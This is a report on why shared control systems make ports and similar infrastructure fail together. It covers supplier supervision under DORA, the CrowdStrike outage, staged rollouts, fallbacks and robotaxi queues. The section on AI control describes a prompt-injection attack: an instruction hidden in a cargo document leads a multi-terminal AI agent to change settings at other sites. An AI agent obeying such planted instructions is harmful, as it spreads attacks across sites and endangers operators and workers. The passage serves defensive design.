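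Using more providers helped when Kohli fed false information to just one of them. The market fell by up to 1.05% when that provider served 80% of the agents, but by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When the false information reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% however many there were. The combined changes to trading roughly halved that fall, even though every model was wrong.

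The simulated agents follow fixed formulas and are not language models, and the market contains only the shares of 20 large American companies. The 63% reduction is fairly robust within the simulation, staying between 59% and 70% under 14 other sets of assumptions. It is unknown how well the result would hold in real markets, and ports resemble the simulation even less than those markets do.

Port terminals that use different AI models could still fail together if the models respond to an event in the same way. Ten terminals with ten different models could all send their trucks to the same neighbour when a road closes, or all restart at the same minute after a power cut and overload the supply. To avoid this, an operator can assign each terminal a different alternative route and restart time without buying a second model. Safety limits can vary less, because a terminal can stop its cranes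 at a lower wind speed than its neighbours do but cannot safely run them in winds stronger than they can bear.

### What a second system costs

Writing several versions of a program used to cost nearly that many times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on a software-engineering blog, notes that language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are experimenting with many versions again. But if one model writes all the versions, they may be more like 27 programs by one student than programs by 27 different students. Cheaper code also doesn't remove the other costs of using different systems.

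Littlewood and colleagues describe the extra work that using different versions requires. Developers must write and check each version, though they can save some effort by running the versions against each other and investigating the differences. The specification needs extra care, because any ambiguity will make correct versions disagree. Someone also has to design the part that chooses between the versions, and a fault in that part can stop them all.

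Each extra system also gives attackers more code to search for flaws. If two controllers can each move the cranes, and each independently has a 1% chance of being broken into in a given year, the yearly chance that an attacker gains control of the cranes rises from 1% to about 2%. The operator must install patches for both controllers and monitor both suppliers' access. A safety program that can only block movements adds less danger, because an attacker who controls it can stop the terminal but cannot drop a container.

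Using two systems also divides the people who understand them. A port with ten engineers may end up with five for each system, and the second team gets little practice if its system is mostly on standby. Keeping the teams apart can also make mistakes harder to catch. Boeing decided against different software versions for its 777 because they would have required limits on communication between its software and system engineers. That communication helps to catch mistakes in the specification, which would affect every version. Airbus, however, did use different software versions on its A320, A330 and A340.

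Switching to another provider also requires spare capacity, and there may not be enough if everyone switches at once. Kohli cites an estimate that the largest provider of AI models to businesses received 40% of business spending on them in December 2025. If spending roughly reflects use, the other providers would need two-thirds more capacity to take over all of its work. With only 20% more, they could take on less than a third of it. A port could pay to reserve capacity, and its needs are probably small compared with the whole market's. It could also send some of its everyday work to the second provider. This would show that the connection works, but not that the provider could handle the rest of the port's work when everyone else is switching too.

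Despite these costs, a second system can be a better investment than further work on the first. In one experiment that Littlewood and colleagues cite, a second version masked about 70% of the first version's failures. Improving a single version gets steadily harder because the remaining faults rarely cause failures.

### How finance supervises common suppliers

A single bank or port cannot see how many of its competitors use the same supplier, and it has little influence over a large cloud company. Financial regulators in Europe have begun to supervise such suppliers directly.

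Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), financial firms keep registers of their contracts for technology services. The EU's supervisors for banking, insurance and securities markets use these registers to identify critical suppliers. They consider how much of the financial system depends on a supplier, whether it supports important functions, and how easily firms could replace it, according to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) from ESMA, the securities markets supervisor.

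On 18 November 2025, the supervisors designated 19 suppliers as critical, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft among them. The supervisors will examine whether each supplier manages its risks well enough to keep its services running.

Outside suppliers caused a third of technology failures in finance, according to the first annual report under Dora (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). Supervisors' control over cloud companies could still be limited, even though Dora's third-party list includes some of the companies' EU subsidiaries (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*).

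Britain has a similar regime for suppliers it calls critical third parties. The Treasury chooses them, and three regulators, including the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), oversee them and periodically review whether they still belong on the list, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*.

The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle companies. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. Wraight reports that the oversight applies only to specific services that matter to the whole financial system, such as certain technology platforms. Banks and other firms remain responsible for the risks from their own suppliers.

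In January 2026 a committee of the British parliament recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The nine suppliers on the first list include cloud companies that also sell AI models, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic.

Both regimes mainly try to make common suppliers more reliable, and both leave firms dependent on them. In the sharing condition, good supervision lowers q, the probability that the shared system fails, but does not change the loss when every customer stops together. Customers could also gain false confidence if they treat a supplier's designation as a mark of quality, when it means only that the supplier's failure would do a lot of damage.

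### Whether ports and energy have an equivalent

Cybersecurity laws for ports and energy companies concentrate on the operators. The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 requires both industries to manage the security risks from their suppliers. It also regulates cloud companies directly and lets EU authorities jointly assess the risks of important supply chains. Unlike DORA in finance, it does not give port or energy regulators a list of critical suppliers to supervise. A British bill introduced in November 2025 came closer by proposing to let regulators in industries such as transport and energy designate critical suppliers.

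The registers may be the part of DORA most worth copying. If every terminal recorded its control software, model provider, cloud and login service in the same format, a regulator could find out before an outage which ports would stop together. The register would also be valuable to attackers, so the regulator would have to guard it closely. A register would cost far less than a second control system, and it would help operators decide where a second system is worth the money.

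## Isolation: keeping a fault or a bad update local

An operator that keeps one shared control system can still limit how far a fault in it spreads. It can divide the network, separate the login systems, release changes in stages, and run several copies of a service for different groups of sites. Each of these measures still leaves some ways for a fault to spread.

### Dividing the network

*Segmentation* means dividing a network so that a fault or intruder in one part cannot reach the others. A company with several terminals needs to separate its sites from one another. Within each site, it also needs to separate the office network, or information technology (IT), which handles email and invoices, from the control network, or operational technology (OT), which runs the cranes and gates.

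Both barriers slow malware that attacks every machine it can reach, as NotPetya did on Maersk's flat network. Barriers between sites may also let an operator that suspects an attack disconnect only one terminal, rather than several as DP World and Transnet did.

Some traffic still has to cross, because the terminal operating system takes bookings from the office side and sends work orders to the cranes. A wrong work order therefore passes as ordinary traffic. Dragos, an industrial security company, singles out remote access and wireless networks as needing particular attention in its blog post *Who's Allowed on the Bridge*. Dragos sells this kind of protection, but the Nagoya attack supports its point about remote access, since the attackers most likely got in through a maintenance connection.

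The ten-terminal example shows roughly how reliable the barriers must be. With ten different systems on an open network, one break-in stopped all ten terminals in 9.6% of years. If barriers keep nine out of ten break-ins from spreading, all ten still stop in almost 1% of years, about as often as with one shared system that fails once a century. If they contain 99 out of 100, the figure falls to about 0.1%. A few forgotten connections can therefore cancel most of the benefit.

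### Separating the login systems

An attacker with an administrator's stolen login can get through a network barrier, because administrators need to cross it to do their work. Giving each terminal its own identity system prevents this, because an account at one terminal does not exist at the others. It also keeps the failure of one login service from locking out staff everywhere.

Separate accounts give less protection than separate systems. If an administrator uses one account for the office and another for the cranes, an attacker who steals one does not get the other. But if both accounts are stored in the same directory, an attacker who wipes it deletes both.

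Terminals with separate account registers may still manage them with the same tools. Wolski (2026), who worked in information security at Port Houston, writes in *Op-Ed* that attackers reached a server there in August 2021 through a previously unknown flaw in a widely used password reset tool. Two terminals using that tool would have had the same weakness even if their accounts were separate. Separation also creates work. When an employee leaves, someone has to close an account in every system, and attackers can easily get in through one that is forgotten.

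### What CrowdStrike sent in July 2024

Neither barrier protects much against a bad update from a trusted supplier, because each machine fetches the update itself. The largest example came from CrowdStrike, whose program Falcon monitors computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike updates Falcon in two ways. It extensively tests new versions of the program, which include the machine-learning models. It sends out small files of detection rules separately so that it can respond quickly to new methods of attack. One of these files crashed Windows machines around the world on 19 July 2024.

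CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a version of Falcon released that February, which introduced a type of rule for detecting misuse of the channels through which Windows programs exchange messages. The rule type's definition listed 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. This did no harm for months, because every rule in the tests and early releases accepted any value for the 21st input, so Falcon never had to read it. One of the rules released on 19 July required a specific value. When Falcon tried to read the missing input, it went past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

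An automated checker had approved the file. It relied on the same definition and also expected 21 items, so the check and the rule were wrong in the same way.

### Why it reached so many machines

The faulty file was available from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft estimated that it crashed about 8.5 million devices in those 78 minutes.

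CrowdStrike had no staged rollout for these files, in which a small group would receive them first and the release would widen only if that group had no problems. It relied on testing from March and on the success of earlier rules of the same type. The update does not seem to have been very urgent, since CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives its purpose as gathering data on possible new attack techniques.

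Windows machines that were switched off for those 78 minutes were unaffected. Machines running Linux or macOS were also unaffected because they do not use the file, as CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains. A company therefore kept any servers it ran on Linux, but it could lose Windows machines in every segment of its network, even if the network was well divided.

Withdrawing the file did not repair the machines that already had it. Falcon's driver loads early when Windows starts, to catch malware that also starts early, so many machines crashed again before they could download a correction. Staff had to start each one in a reduced mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they first needed its recovery key. At ten minutes per machine, 8.5 million repairs would take about 1.4 million hours.

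CrowdStrike reported that by 29 July, about 99% as many Windows installations were online as before the update. This figure includes machines that never crashed, so it does not show what share of the crashed machines had recovered. But most of the crashed machines probably had, because the number of installations online normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

### What CrowdStrike changed

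CrowdStrike corrected the number of items and made Falcon check the length of the list before reading from it. The company also began testing every new rule rather than relying on a test of the first rule of each type.

The most widely applicable change is to release new rules in stages. CrowdStrike now tries each rule on a small group, then on successively larger ones. It waits at each stage to collect data and can withdraw the rule if something goes wrong. Customers can also choose where and when to accept new rules, so a port could put them on a few office computers first and on the machines that control its cranes last.

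### A rollout to a thousand sites

Suppose an operator is updating 1,000 sites, and the new version has a fault that stops each site an hour after the update. The operator updates ten sites (1%) first. If it waits for that hour to pass before updating the rest, those ten stop and the other 990 still have the old version. If it waits only ten minutes, the first ten still look healthy, so it continues and all 1,000 may stop.

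| Rollout plan | Sites that stop |
|---|---|
| All sites at once | 1,000 |
| 1%, then all sites after 10 minutes | 1,000 |
| 1%, 10% and then all sites, 20 minutes apart | 1,000 |
| 1%, 10% and then all sites, 45 minutes apart | 100 |
| 1%, then all sites after more than an hour | 10 |

The table assumes that the operator stops the rollout as soon as the first site fails. Adding a stage does not help if the waits are too short, as the third plan shows.

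The CrowdStrike fault appeared almost immediately, so the supplier would have caught it by waiting even a short time after the first stage of a rollout. If that stage had covered 1% of the machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. That would still be a serious outage, so a supplier with so many customers should start with far less than 1%.

### Faults that the first stage misses

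A fault may appear only in a rare situation. If each site encounters that situation once in 100 days on average, there is about a 0.4% chance that at least one of ten sites will encounter it in the first hour. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault, the operator would have to run the new version at ten sites for about 30 days, or at 100 sites for about three days.

Once all 1,000 sites have the new version, about ten a day will encounter the situation. If they encounter it at different times, the operator can still go back to the old version after the first few failures. But if the trigger is a particular date or a storm that covers the whole region, the sites fail together and releasing the update in stages has not helped. An attacker can also arrange for this to happen. The tax-software update of 22 June 2017 contained only a hidden back door, and the attackers sent NotPetya through it on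 27 June. Watching the first machines for an hour after the update would not have revealed a problem.

The choice of the first ten sites also matters. If a fault affects only one make of crane, which 5% of sites use, ten sites picked at random will include none with that crane about 60% of the time. An operator that knows what equipment each site uses can easily avoid this by including at least one site with each type.

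Faults that do not stop anything are harder to notice. Suppose a new version sends one container in 1,000 to the wrong slot. If each of the ten sites handles 100 containers an hour, together they will misplace about one container in the first hour, and staff will probably assume it was an ordinary error. To catch such a fault, the operator has to count misplaced containers for days and compare the count with that of sites on the old version.

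### Security fixes that cannot wait

When an update repairs a security flaw, the sites that wait for it remain open to attack. Let b be the chance that the update stops every site that receives it, and a the chance that an attacker breaks into any given waiting site during the wait. If the operator updates all the sites at once, an average of 1,000 × b sites stop. If it updates ten sites first, the average number of sites stopped or broken into is about

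10 × b + 990 × a

If a break-in does as much damage as a stoppage, waiting is therefore better when a is smaller than b. With b = 0.5%, an hour's wait is worthwhile unless attackers would break into more than one in 200 of the waiting sites in that hour. Few flaws are that dangerous, but an operator may face one if attackers are already breaking into its systems.

Sites that stop together may cause greater losses than the same number stopping separately, which is a reason to wait before installing a fix everywhere. The fix is more urgent if the malware spreads by itself, because one unprotected site can infect the rest. Good barriers between sites reduce that danger and give the operator more time to release the fix in stages. The operator may also be able to block the vulnerable connection in the meantime.

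Haste has its own risks: Cloudflare's second outage, in December 2025, began with a security fix.

### Independent copies of one service

A company can run a service as several independent copies, each serving some of the company's sites. If one copy crashes, overloads or receives a bad update, only the sites it serves stop. With 1,000 sites divided evenly among ten copies, the failure of one copy stops 100 sites.

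Sites that share a copy are better spread across regions, because neighbouring terminals are the ones that can take each other's cargo. If each of the ten terminals in the example uses a different copy, the failure of one copy stops one terminal, and the other nine have room for its containers. If each copy fails independently in 1% of years, the expected loss is the same as with ten completely different systems.

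However, the copies run the same software, so they will not be fully independent. A flaw in the code, a bad data feed, or a fault in the program that assigns sites to copies can affect all of them. An operator that updates every copy on the same day loses most of the protection against bad updates. Each copy also needs its own spare capacity, which costs more than a shared reserve.

### Cloudflare's "Code Orange: Fail Small"

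After its outages in November and December 2025, Cloudflare began an engineering programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small". Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), published on 1 May, announced that the programme was complete.

The programme's main tool, Snapstone, sends out configuration changes gradually, monitors network health, and reverses changes that cause problems. It can handle data files such as the one behind the November outage. Cloudflare uses Snapstone for most configuration changes, so a few may still reach the whole network at once.

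Cloudflare also changed its machines so that when they cannot read a new file, they keep using the last good version where possible. If there isn't one, a machine either carries on without the function (*fail open*) or stops the traffic (*fail closed*), depending on which does less harm. The bot detector fails open, because letting in some bots is better than blocking every visitor. A port would have to make the same choice for each function. A crane that can no longer detect people should stop, but if a gate camera breaks, a clerk could read the container number instead.

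Cloudflare has begun to divide its services into independent copies for different groups of customers. One example is Workers, which runs customers' programs on Cloudflare's network. Changes go first to a copy that serves only customers on the free plan, and the most critical groups receive them later and more slowly. Cloudflare started more than 50 such releases in one week, so staged updates can still be frequent. But free customers are a poor test of features that only paying customers use.

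Cloudflare's engineers use the company's own security products to reach its systems, so a large outage could lock them out of the tools they need to fix it. They now have backup login routes for 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using them on 7 April 2026.

AI systems also check all new code against a set of engineering rules, and people do an extra review when the AI finds a possible violation. This should catch many known kinds of mistake. But if the AI misses a violation, that code gets no extra review, whichever team wrote it.

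Cloudflare says these changes would have prevented both outages. That is plausible for the November outage, because the oversized file would have crashed the first machines that received it and spread no further. The failure in the older proxy would have been harder to detect, because it gave every request a score of zero without crashing, so a health check would have to monitor the scores themselves. Cloudflare still planned to extend the new release method to many more systems in May, so some services lacked these protections when the programme ended.

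### What AI control adds

CrowdStrike's machine-learning models went through a slow, careful release process, but the file that caused the crash went through a faster one. An AI-run terminal would have several fast ways to release changes. An operator might treat new model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as a major update, but a new sentence in the model's instructions as a minor edit. The sentence can change decisions at every site just as much, so it needs to go through the same release stages.

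Certification has a similar gap. Microsoft's certification programme tests each new Windows version of Falcon with the rule files that exist at the time, but CrowdStrike can send new files afterwards. If a regulator approved an AI controller for ports, later changes to its instructions or data could make it behave in ways the regulator never tested.

A terminal may also use a model that runs on its supplier's computers. If the supplier replaces the model, every terminal can change at once, and the operator has no chance to try the new model at a few sites first. The operator should insist on a fixed version and decide for itself when each site moves to the next.

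Live data is harder to roll out in stages because it soon goes out of date. A terminal can hold back a new model for a week, but not the current positions of its vehicles. It can instead reject data that looks implausible, such as a ship's cargo list that has suddenly tripled in length, and fall back on the last good version. A list of expected ships is still helpful after an hour, but a record of where people are standing near a crane may be dangerous to rely on after ten seconds.

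An AI agent that works across many sites can undo segmentation. An agent that plans work for ten terminals needs access to all ten, and the network barriers will let its commands through because they are authorized. An attacker could hide an instruction in a cargo document at one terminal and trick the agent into changing settings at the other nine. The agent's access would then let the attack spread between sites, as an administrator's account let NotPetya spread beyond Maersk's Odessa office.

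The safest arrangement is to give each terminal a separate agent, with its own login, that can send information to the other agents but not commands. If one agent must act at many sites, the operator can limit how many it may change in an hour, as in a staged rollout. With a limit of ten, a bad decision that staff notice within the hour reaches at most ten of the 1,000 sites.

### What the US Coast Guard requires

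The US Coast Guard published its maritime cybersecurity rule in the Federal Register (2025) on 17 January 2025. It covers US-flagged ships, port facilities and offshore installations. *Understanding the Coast Guard's Cybersecurity Rule* (Baker and Echols, 2025) describes it as the first enforceable federal framework of its kind.

Operators must separate their IT networks from their OT networks, and log and monitor every connection between the two. Staff need separate credentials for critical IT and OT systems. Operators may not connect OT equipment to the public internet unless it needs the connection to operate.

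The rule does not require barriers between sites. A company could connect the control networks of ten terminals to each other and still comply, as long as it kept them separate from its office networks. One cybersecurity plan may cover several similar facilities if it addresses the specific risks of each. The U.S. Coast Guard's June 2026 guidance, *Cybersecurity Assessment Initial Scoping and Process*, does mention dependencies that could disrupt operations, so a careful assessment should find links between sites.

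The required measures don't include staged rollout either. Operators must deal "without delay" with flaws that attackers are known to have used. But they may use other documented protections in place of a patch, so they could try the patch at a few sites first.

The U.S. Coast Guard is phasing the rule in:

| Deadline | What operators must do |
|---|---|
| 16 July 2025 | Start reporting cyber incidents |
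| 12 January 2026 | Train staff |
| 16 July 2027 | Appoint a cybersecurity officer, assess their systems, and submit a plan that covers segmentation |

Baker and Echols report that the Coast Guard had asked whether ships should get two to five more years. The Coast Guard's August 2026 bulletin, *Applicability of MTSA Cybersecurity Requirements for Inactive Vessels*, still uses the July 2027 date. In MarineLink's *As USCG Cyber Rules Loom, Assessing Security Risks of Crew Connectivity* (2026), the head of the consultancy BroCoTec warns of a bottleneck before the deadline and calls segmentation "a big job". BroCoTec sells help with this work, so it has an interest in making it sound urgent, but separating old equipment that has shared a network for years is slow.

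### What NIS2 requires

The EU's NIS2 directive is less specific. Its Article 21 requires operators in critical industries, including ports, to take appropriate and proportionate measures against cyber risks. It lists areas such as backups and access control but not segmentation, which the directive's preamble mentions only as one of several basic good practices. A separate EU regulation of October 2024 requires cloud companies, data centres and other digital suppliers to segment their networks. An AI-run terminal's cloud supplier may therefore have a clearer duty to divide its network than the terminal does.

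EU countries had until 17 October 2024 to put NIS2 into national law. On 8 July 2026 the Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to do so completely, and asked for fines, according to the European Commission's *July infringements package* (2026). Passwork's *NIS2 compliance latest news* (2026) reports that the Dutch Senate had approved a law on 7 July, which was due to take effect on 15 August. Rotterdam's national rules were therefore due almost two years late.

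The Commission proposed amendments to NIS2 in January 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Easing the NIS2 Burden*, they would narrow its scope without materially changing the main security duties. The amendments are therefore unlikely to add a requirement for barriers between ports.

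## Fallback: running without the shared system

Barriers and staged releases limit how many sites an outage reaches. An affected site's *fallback*, its reduced way of operating when the main control system is unavailable, determines what it can still do. Each of the four main kinds of fallback works only if the operator has prepared for it.

| Fallback | Staff | Records | Spare capacity | What to test |
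|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual work | People who know the job and can reach the machines | A recent offline list of cargo, positions and customs status | Extra shifts, and yard space for cargo that has to wait | A busy shift without the system |
| Simpler local controller | Someone on site who can start and supervise it | Its own copy of the yard map and the login list | Computers at the site | Operation with the outside network unplugged |
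| Minimal risk condition, often a stop | Crews who can free stopped machines | The last known position of each machine | Safe places to stop, and recovery vehicles | Many machines stopping at once |
| Rebuilding from offline copies | Engineers who can rebuild the login service | Disconnected copies, and the keys that open them | Clean replacement machines | A complete, timed restore |

An outage may call for four responses: a crane that loses contact with the main system stops, a local controller lowers the crane's load, staff release urgent cargo by hand, and engineers rebuild the main system.

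Offline backups can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a silent fault, such as a lost encryption key, ruins a terminal's backup once in five years on average. If engineers test a full restore once a year and repair any fault they find, the backup will be useless about 9% of the time. With monthly tests, that falls below 1%. After five years without a test, there is a 63% chance that the backup no longer works.

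Even a good copy of the records is out of date. If a terminal that handles 100 containers a day made its last copy twelve hours before an outage, then moved 40 a day by hand for three days, the copy is wrong for about 170 containers. Staff have to correct those records before the cranes restart, so they need to write down every manual move.

### How long the backlog lasts

Suppose this terminal receives 100 containers a day, can handle 120 with its system running, and manages 40 by hand. Each day of outage leaves 60 containers waiting. Once the system is back, the terminal can clear only 20 a day beyond the new arrivals, so one day of outage takes three further days to clear. A three-day outage leaves 180 containers and costs nine days of recovery. In general,

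recovery days per day of outage = (arrivals − manual output) / (full capacity − arrivals)

| Manual output per day | Full capacity per day | Recovery after a three-day outage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 15 days |
| 40 | 120 | 9 days |
| 70 | 120 | 4.5 days |
| 40 | 110 | 18 days |
| 40 | 140 | 4.5 days |

Spare capacity matters as much as manual skill. In this example, raising normal capacity by 20 containers a day shortens the recovery as much as handling 30 more a day by hand. A terminal that runs close to its limit to save money will recover very slowly, even if its clerks are good at working manually.

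The total delay, added up across all containers, grows with the square of the outage's length. A one-day outage causes 120 container-days of delay and a three-day outage causes 1,080, nine times as much. Halving the length of an outage therefore removes three-quarters of the delay.

Manual work can do more good than its volume suggests, because staff can choose what to move first. If fewer than 40 containers a day hold medicines or fresh food, none of those need to wait. But the yard has room for only 120 extra containers, so this terminal has to turn ships away after two days.

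The formula assumes that ships keep arriving as usual. If another port has room, some ships will go there instead, which shortens the queue at the first port and lengthens the queue at the second.

### When every machine asks for help

Remote staff are also a fallback, but they can become backlogged within minutes, as Waymo's did in San Francisco. If λ requests arrive per hour and each takes s hours to handle, they create λs hours of work per hour, and the queue grows when λs exceeds c, the number of people answering.

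In a hypothetical fleet of 900 cars, each car needs help every three hours on a normal day, which makes 300 requests an hour. At one minute each, these requests keep five people busy. The operator employs 15, three times as many as it needs.

Then a power cut knocks out the traffic lights, and each moving car sends a request every 15 minutes. The fleet now sends 3,600 requests an hour, enough work for 60 people. The 15 staff can answer 900 an hour, so at first the queue grows by 45 cars a minute.

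The queue stops growing when only 225 cars are still moving. Waiting cars send no new requests, and the 225 produce 15 a minute, which is as many as the staff can answer. By then 675 cars, three-quarters of the fleet, are standing still, and each waits 45 minutes for an answer.

| Change | Cars standing still | Average time per request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 675 | 45 minutes |
| Half as many requests per moving car | 450 | 30 minutes |
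| Twice as many staff | 450 | 15 minutes |
| Both | Few | Short, but with no margin |

The operator could also park about 675 cars at the start. This would take as many cars out of service as the jam would, but they would be at the roadside instead of in junctions.

Some Chinese cities set minimum numbers of remote staff. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) reports that Shanghai's rules of October 2026 require one remote safety officer per car by default, or one per three cars with approval. The guide is unofficial, and its compiler used language models and warns that it is not authoritative. Jiangmen, in southern China, also requires at least one officer per three cars. At that ratio, the fleet in the example would have 300 officers, five times as many as it would need even in the power cut.

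Such a ratio is expensive and protects only against a queue. If the cars lose their connection, 300 officers can help no more of them than 15 can. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. To help with a lost connection, the backup would need its own network link as well as its own staff.

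### Why a safe stop can block a city

The AVSC, an industry group that publishes safety practices for automated vehicles, describes two responses when a driverless car cannot handle a situation (AVSC, 2023). The car enters a minimal risk condition, and it can request advice from a remote person, who does not steer.

Stopping is usually sensible for a single car, because other drivers go around it and a crew soon arrives. But when a hundred cars stop together, the traffic around them no longer flows and the crews are already busy.

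In a hypothetical city with 100 equal stretches of two-lane road, cars stop at random. One stopped car leaves a lane open, but two on the same stretch may block both lanes. Ten stopped cars produce on average 0.45 pairs that share a stretch, and a hundred produce about 50, so ten times as many cars create 110 times as many chances of a complete blockage. Drivers who turn off to avoid one blockage are also likely to meet another.

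Recovery slows down at the same time. Five crews that each need half an hour per car would take ten hours to free a hundred cars. Shanghai's rules also require operators to send staff to a stranded driverless car within 15 minutes. Doing that for a hundred cars at once would take nearly a hundred crews, all driving through the jam.

People on board used to provide a simpler fallback. The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) require trained safety staff in highly automated passenger and freight vehicles, but let operators monitor driverless taxis remotely instead. If the shared system fails, those taxis have to move out of the way with no one on board to drive them.

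A car that loses the shared system could use a simple local controller, which needs no network, to drive slowly to the next safe stopping place. In a port, a yard vehicle could pull into a parking lane, and a crane could set down its container before it stops. These abilities are modest, but the designer has to include them from the start, with sensors and maps on the machine itself.

### Fallbacks that fail together

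Shared causes of failure weaken fallbacks just as they weaken redundant control systems. If manual work and a local controller each fail 10% of the time, but half of those failures come from one shared cause, such as a yard map stored only on the main server, both fail at the same time about 5% of the time, instead of 1% if their failures were independent.

The shared part is often something nobody thinks of as control equipment. Maersk's office phones, for example, ran over the network that NotPetya disabled. An emergency manual may be stored on the server that has failed, or the local controller may check passwords with a central login service. The easiest way to find these dependencies is to disconnect the main system and see what else stops.

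Fallbacks can also run out when many sites need them at once. If ten terminals each planned to hire 20 crane drivers from the same agency, which had 50, each plan would pass an audit, but a shared outage would leave most of the terminals without drivers. Recovery engineers, spare laptops and room at a neighbouring terminal can run out in the same way, so someone has to add up what all the sites that share a system plan to use.

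Communication also needs preparation. NCSC's *Communicating under pressure* (2026), joint guidance published by New Zealand's cyber security agency, advises service providers to establish response teams, decision-making authority and contacts with government before an outage, and to practise using them regularly. For a port, these contacts would include hauliers, whose phone numbers should also be kept outside the booking system.

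### What staff forget when AI does the work

Manual work depends on people who still know how to do it. Striking recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to point out growths in the bowel. In the three months before the AI was introduced, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI.

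The study doesn't prove that AI caused the decline. Nobody assigned patients at random, and the clinics performed 74% more examinations in the second period, so doctors may have been more rushed. But if AI caused even part of the decline, that is worrying for ports, because the doctors were still doing nearly half of their examinations without AI, which is far more practice than an annual drill provides.

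Some skills last longer than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still handle the aircraft reasonably well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising failed instruments.

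If ports are similar, crane drivers may keep their manual skills while planners lose the ability to work out which container to move next. A drill in which drivers move a few containers under manual control would then test the skill least likely to have faded.

New staff may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers, most of them early in their careers, learn an unfamiliar programming library. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant, and they averaged 50% on a test afterwards, while the others averaged 67%. The experiment covered a single short task, so it shows little about years of work, but planners hired after a port automates have no earlier skill to refresh.

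### Could an automated port do what Maersk's staff did?

An automated port could probably still improvise most of its office work, as Maersk's staff did in 2017, if it had an offline list of its cargo and customs officers were as patient as they were then.

The physical work would be much harder. A crane without a cab needs a working remote desk, and people cannot safely walk into a yard where driverless vehicles may restart. The yard's layout may also be an obstacle. A human planner tends to keep containers for one ship or customer together, so staff can guess where to look. A program that optimises every slot can scatter them in a pattern that staff cannot follow without it.

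The number of staff also matters. If the terminal in the backlog example cut its staff by three-quarters when it automated, and manual output fell in proportion, it would move only 10 containers a day by hand instead of 40. A three-day outage would then take 13.5 days to clear instead of nine. Manual output could even be zero if the remaining staff are engineers who have never worked in a yard.

An automated port therefore could not simply copy Maersk, but it can prepare substitutes. It can print the yard map every few hours, give cranes a local mode that works without the central system, and keep a small area where people handle urgent cargo with ordinary vehicles every day. Keeping the manual area makes the port somewhat less efficient all year round, but it gives staff regular practice.

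### China's standard for automated driving

China has gone furthest in legally requiring a fallback for lost connections. It published its first mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, and the standard takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. It covers Level 3 vehicles, in which a person must take over when asked, and Level 4 vehicles, which don't need anyone to take over.

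The June 2026 draft addressed the kind of failure reported in Wuhan. According to 凤凰网科技's hundred-day review, it required a car to respond sensibly using its own systems when communications were unstable or remote help failed. Global China EV's *Lidar mandate in China's first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked* (2026) adds that a Level 4 system could not rely on remote assistance to do the driving.

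The final text covers remote assistance, TechNode reports. It also specifies when and how a car must carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). Published summaries don't repeat the draft's clause on failed communications. The clause is probably still in the standard, since the ministry allowed only eight days for comments on the draft and published the standard about five weeks later, but a manufacturer should check the wording.

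The rule on remote assistance may not prevent a queue like the one in San Francisco. A car that waits for a person to confirm that a dark junction is clear is still doing its own driving, so it could arguably comply with the rule while blocking the road.

Under the final standard, inspectors review the manufacturer's safety management and written safety case, and outside laboratories test the vehicle on tracks, on roads and in simulation. The summaries mention no test in which a whole fleet loses contact. The benchmark is a competent and attentive human driver, which suits a single vehicle. A fleet needs a further benchmark because a server failure can stop all its vehicles at once, which doesn't happen with human drivers.

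Newly approved models must comply from July 2027. Under the draft, already approved models had about another year to comply, so some cars on Chinese roads could lack the required fallback until mid-2028.

### How China resumed robotaxi permits

Before the standard took effect, Chinese regulators ended the suspension of new permits that had followed the Wuhan stoppage. San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that robotaxis were authorised again by 23 July 2026, after several months. Tessier (2026) reported that month in *Robotaxis en Chine* that Momenta, a Chinese maker of driving software, had obtained a licence to test robotaxis in Shenzhen.

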